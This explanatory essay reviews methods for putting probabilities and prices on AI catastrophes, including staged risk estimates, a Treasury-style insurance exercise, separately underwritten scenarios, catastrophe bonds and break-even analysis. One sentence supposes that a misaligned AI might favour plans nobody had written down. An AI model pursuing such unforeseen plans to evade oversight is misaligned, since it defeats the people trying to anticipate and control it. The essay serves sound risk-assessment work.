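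Assessors work through a list of the system's abilities, knowledge, connections to the world and possible areas of impact. For each item, they describe a path from the system to a harm and estimate the probability of each step. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a 10% chance that somebody then misuses it and a 20% chance that the misuse causes a disaster. Multiplying these gives 1%. If all three estimates are half what they should be, the true figure is 8%, and if all three are double, it is 0.125%. For a $500 billion loss, the expected loss is $40 billion in the first case and about $0.6 billion in the second. Separating the steps lets critics see which estimate they dispute, though the uncertainty remains.

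Assessors choose from six bands of severity and nine of likelihood to avoid false precision. But wide bands make expected losses imprecise. If a likelihood band ran from 1% to 10%, the expected loss from a $500 billion outcome could be anywhere from $5 billion to $50 billion.

The final report card shows the highest risk level in each group of scenarios, not the average, so mild scenarios do not lower the level reported for severe ones. When members of a team still disagree after discussing their reasons, the team uses the highest estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues intend this rule to prevent underestimation, but it may overcorrect. If five equally good assessors made independent errors, typically by a factor of ten in either direction, the highest of their estimates would tend to be about 14 times too high. Discussion should reduce this overestimate, though perhaps not by enough.

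Specialists who reviewed the method liked the separate steps and asked for exercises to calibrate assessors. The spreadsheet that implements the method was still in early user testing when the paper appeared, and the paper has no data on whether the estimates are accurate.

### Putting a price on disasters that have not happened

Each year the US Treasury describes a hypothetical terrorist attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. This is part of a programme Congress created after the attacks of September 11, in which the government shares insurers' losses from a very large terrorist attack. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the Treasury do the same for AI.

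In the 2026 exercise, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury supplies the coordinates. Each insurer estimates its total loss and splits it into what it would pay and what the government would pay. An outside firm then combines the answers anonymously. In one earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the losses came to more than $240 billion.

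The exercise is practical. All but the smallest relevant insurers have had to take part since 2017, at least 90% of them respond, and the whole programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. The quality of the answers is harder to judge because none of the attacks has happened. Carpenter and colleagues point out that terrorism insurance, which looked hopeless in 2001, is now a thriving business, but the government's promise to pay for the worst losses explains that at least as well.

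AI insurance is at a much earlier stage. EconoFact, which explains economic policy, cites a 2025 report that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need for lawsuits, and says that insurers lack reliable data on large AI losses. Insurers need a probability to set a premium, but the lack of data is less of a problem for the Treasury's exercise, which mainly estimates how much damage a specified event would do. Calculating an expected loss would still require a probability. A $240 billion disaster adds $2.4 billion to the expected loss if its chance is 1%, and $24 million if its chance is 0.01%.

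An AI failure also differs in scale from a plane crash in Virginia, because it could spread through many countries and set off other failures. The essay concedes this but still argues for experimenting, which seems reasonable given how little the experiments would require.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. An agency then combines the estimates with data from real events, publishes them with the scenario, and commissions another scenario. The two groups work separately because someone who has spent weeks writing a frightening scenario is poorly placed to judge it nearly impossible.

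In the paper's model, an analyst who never imagines new disasters underestimates the risk by (1 − π) × λ × ξ, where λ is how often the imagined disasters occur, ξ is their average cost and π is the share of them the analyst would have noticed anyway. With one $500 billion disaster expected every hundred years and a π of 0.3, the analyst misses $3.5 billion a year. This estimate depends on the underwriters being right on average, which the model assumes and can't test.

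Specific scenarios complicate probability estimates. In one past Treasury scenario, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The probability of exactly that happening was practically zero, but the relevant probability is that of any similar attack. The underwriters would need to know which of the two to estimate.

The model also averages the scenarios within each category of risk. If a category contains one scenario with an expected loss of $5 billion and the writers add nine trivial ones, the average falls to about $0.5 billion, even though the risk hasn't fallen. Averaging makes sense only when the scenarios are attempts to describe the same disaster. If they are different disasters, their expected losses should be added.

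Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The estimates can't be corrected against real events, and writers tend to imagine things similar to what they already know. Attackers could learn from the published stories, and a misaligned AI might favour plans that nobody had written down, so some of the work may have to stay secret. The most persuasive benefit may be that a detailed story contains points where somebody could have intervened, and each of those points can become a trigger for a planned action.

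Financial markets might supply the missing probabilities. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster happens, with a surcharge for developers with weaker safety practices. If investors accepted an extra two percentage points of interest a year on a bond that a catastrophe would wipe out, they would presumably put the chance of that catastrophe at no more than about 2% a year. However, investors would have little use for money after civilisation collapsed, so bond prices would reveal little about the very worst cases.

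### Catastrophes without a probability

US agencies usually have to weigh the costs and benefits of a major regulation, which is hard when a possible catastrophe has no agreed probability. The government's 2003 guidance allowed agencies to present plausible scenarios in such cases. Farber, a legal scholar, complained that it did not explain how to build the scenarios or what to do with them. He proposed that agencies discuss these catastrophes explicitly, using a structure that they and the courts already know from environmental impact statements.

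He particularly likes a method that reduces the problem to three questions: what is the best outcome plausible enough to consider, what is the worst, and how pessimistic should the decision-maker be in weighing them? The degree of pessimism is a number, α, between zero and one, which is the weight on the worst case.

Suppose experts agree on everything in the invented assessment except the chance of the $500 billion loss, which some put at 0.1% and others at 3%. The expected loss is then $0.59 billion using the lower estimate and $15.09 billion using the higher one. A minister who gave the higher loss a weight (α) of 0.2 would act as if the expected loss were $3.5 billion, and one who gave it a weight of 0.5 would act as if it were $7.8 billion. The shutdown system costs $2 billion and saves roughly half the expected loss, so the first minister would narrowly reject it and the second would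 buy it.

A chosen value of α has no more evidence behind it than a guessed probability would. But an elected official has to choose α in public, instead of leaving an analyst to hide the same judgement in a model. The method's weakness is that it only covers scenarios judged "plausible enough to consider", so an agency that doesn't want to consider a catastrophe can declare it implausible.

The government revised its guidance in 2023 but rescinded the revision in January 2025 (Cordes, 2026), so Farber's proposal is still not in effect.

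### What is tested and what is judgement

| Advice | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Put a number beside words such as "very unlikely" | Tested | Readers in 24 countries came closer to the intended meaning |
| Give a best case along with the worst | Partly tested | More trust in sea-level forecasts, but no measure of preparation |
| Add an ordinary range to make readers think about disasters | Tested, with no support | Canadian households gave extreme inflation less weight, or showed no clear change |
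| Publish scenarios without a central forecast | Tried, without a comparison group | Bank of England, 2026 |
| Use exceedance tables | Judgement | Long use in engineering |
| Work backwards from a loss | Tried, with no data on later safety | 110 euro area banks |
| Name a trigger, an action and an owner | Judgement | Flood plans and failures in early 2020 |
| Separate scenario writers from underwriters | Judgement | A mathematical model and the Treasury's exercise |

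### Four objections

An author who can't defend a single probability of AI catastrophe can publish the break-even probability for each precaution. Critics can fairly say that nobody knows whether the chance is 1%, but a decision may not need that much precision. The $2 billion shutdown system, which would halve the chance of the $500 billion loss, pays for itself if that chance is above 0.8%. If the plausible range is 0.3% to 3%, the choice is close and more research would be valuable. A $100 million precaution that also halved the chance would pay for itself above 0.04%. That is below the whole range, so the government should buy it without waiting for a better estimate.

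Underwriting could also cause false alarms. Carpenter and colleagues expect it to calm people down, because professionals will give the wilder stories a low value. That may happen, but their academic model also allows for underwriters who panic, and in the model, false alarms are more likely in the early rounds. An estimate that is $10 billion too high raises the average by $5 billion when there are two scenarios and by $0.5 billion when there are twenty. An agency should therefore be slow to act on the first results.

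People can also keep inventing catastrophes indefinitely. *Dark Speculation*'s stopping rule is to commission another scenario only while the expected gain in knowledge and prevention exceeds the cost of writing and pricing it. Authors should also have to state the overall chance that at least one of their catastrophes occurs, which the Delphi study of AI risks left out. If that chance is well below what the separate probabilities imply, either the scenarios overlap or some of the probabilities are too high.

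Companies have a more selfish but serious objection, which is that a plaintiff could use the sentence "a 1% chance of a $500 billion loss" to show that a company knew about a danger. The sentence would be even more damaging if the company had also turned down a safeguard worth more than it cost. Yet vague language carries a legal risk too, and the good-faith exception in California's SB 53 ought to favour a company that publishes an honest estimate over one that writes "low" while its staff discuss 1%. Companies could also follow the Treasury's method and send their estimates to an outside firm that publishes only the combined results. The public would then not know which company had the most dangerous model, so a regulator should receive the estimates with the companies' names attached.

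### Which scenarios earn a place

A scenario belongs in the summary if leaving it out would change what a reasonable reader decides to do. The $500 billion case clearly belongs there, because the shutdown system can't be justified without it. The $1 billion case can go in a table, unless the summary is also for the person who buys the monitoring. Applying this rule takes judgement, but it limits the number of scenarios, because several disasters that require the same precaution need only one entry. The rule would also have supported a second pandemic scenario in Britain, since a new disease without a vaccine needed different preparations from influenza.

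If nobody can estimate a scenario's probability, the author can ask whether the loss would be too large for the institution to survive and whether each step towards it is consistent with the evidence. If both are true, the author should describe the scenario in a sentence and say plainly that its probability is unknown.

An author should retire a scenario when new evidence rules out a step in its chain of events, or when even the top of its probability range is too low to justify the cheapest useful precaution. If a $50 million measure would halve the chance of the $500 billion loss, that threshold is 0.02%. A scenario that has become likely should also move from the list of unlikely disasters to the baseline. The author should publish the date and reason for each change, so that readers don't mistake a retired worst case for a failed forecast, as many did with RCP8.5.

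A short period without a disaster proves little, so it is a poor reason to drop a disaster scenario. Boredom with the scenario is also a poor reason. The Treasury changes its scenario every year, which teaches insurers to think about new kinds of attack. But a planner who reads only the latest exercise, about a plane over Virginia, may forget to prepare for the earlier scenario of a bomb in Atlanta.
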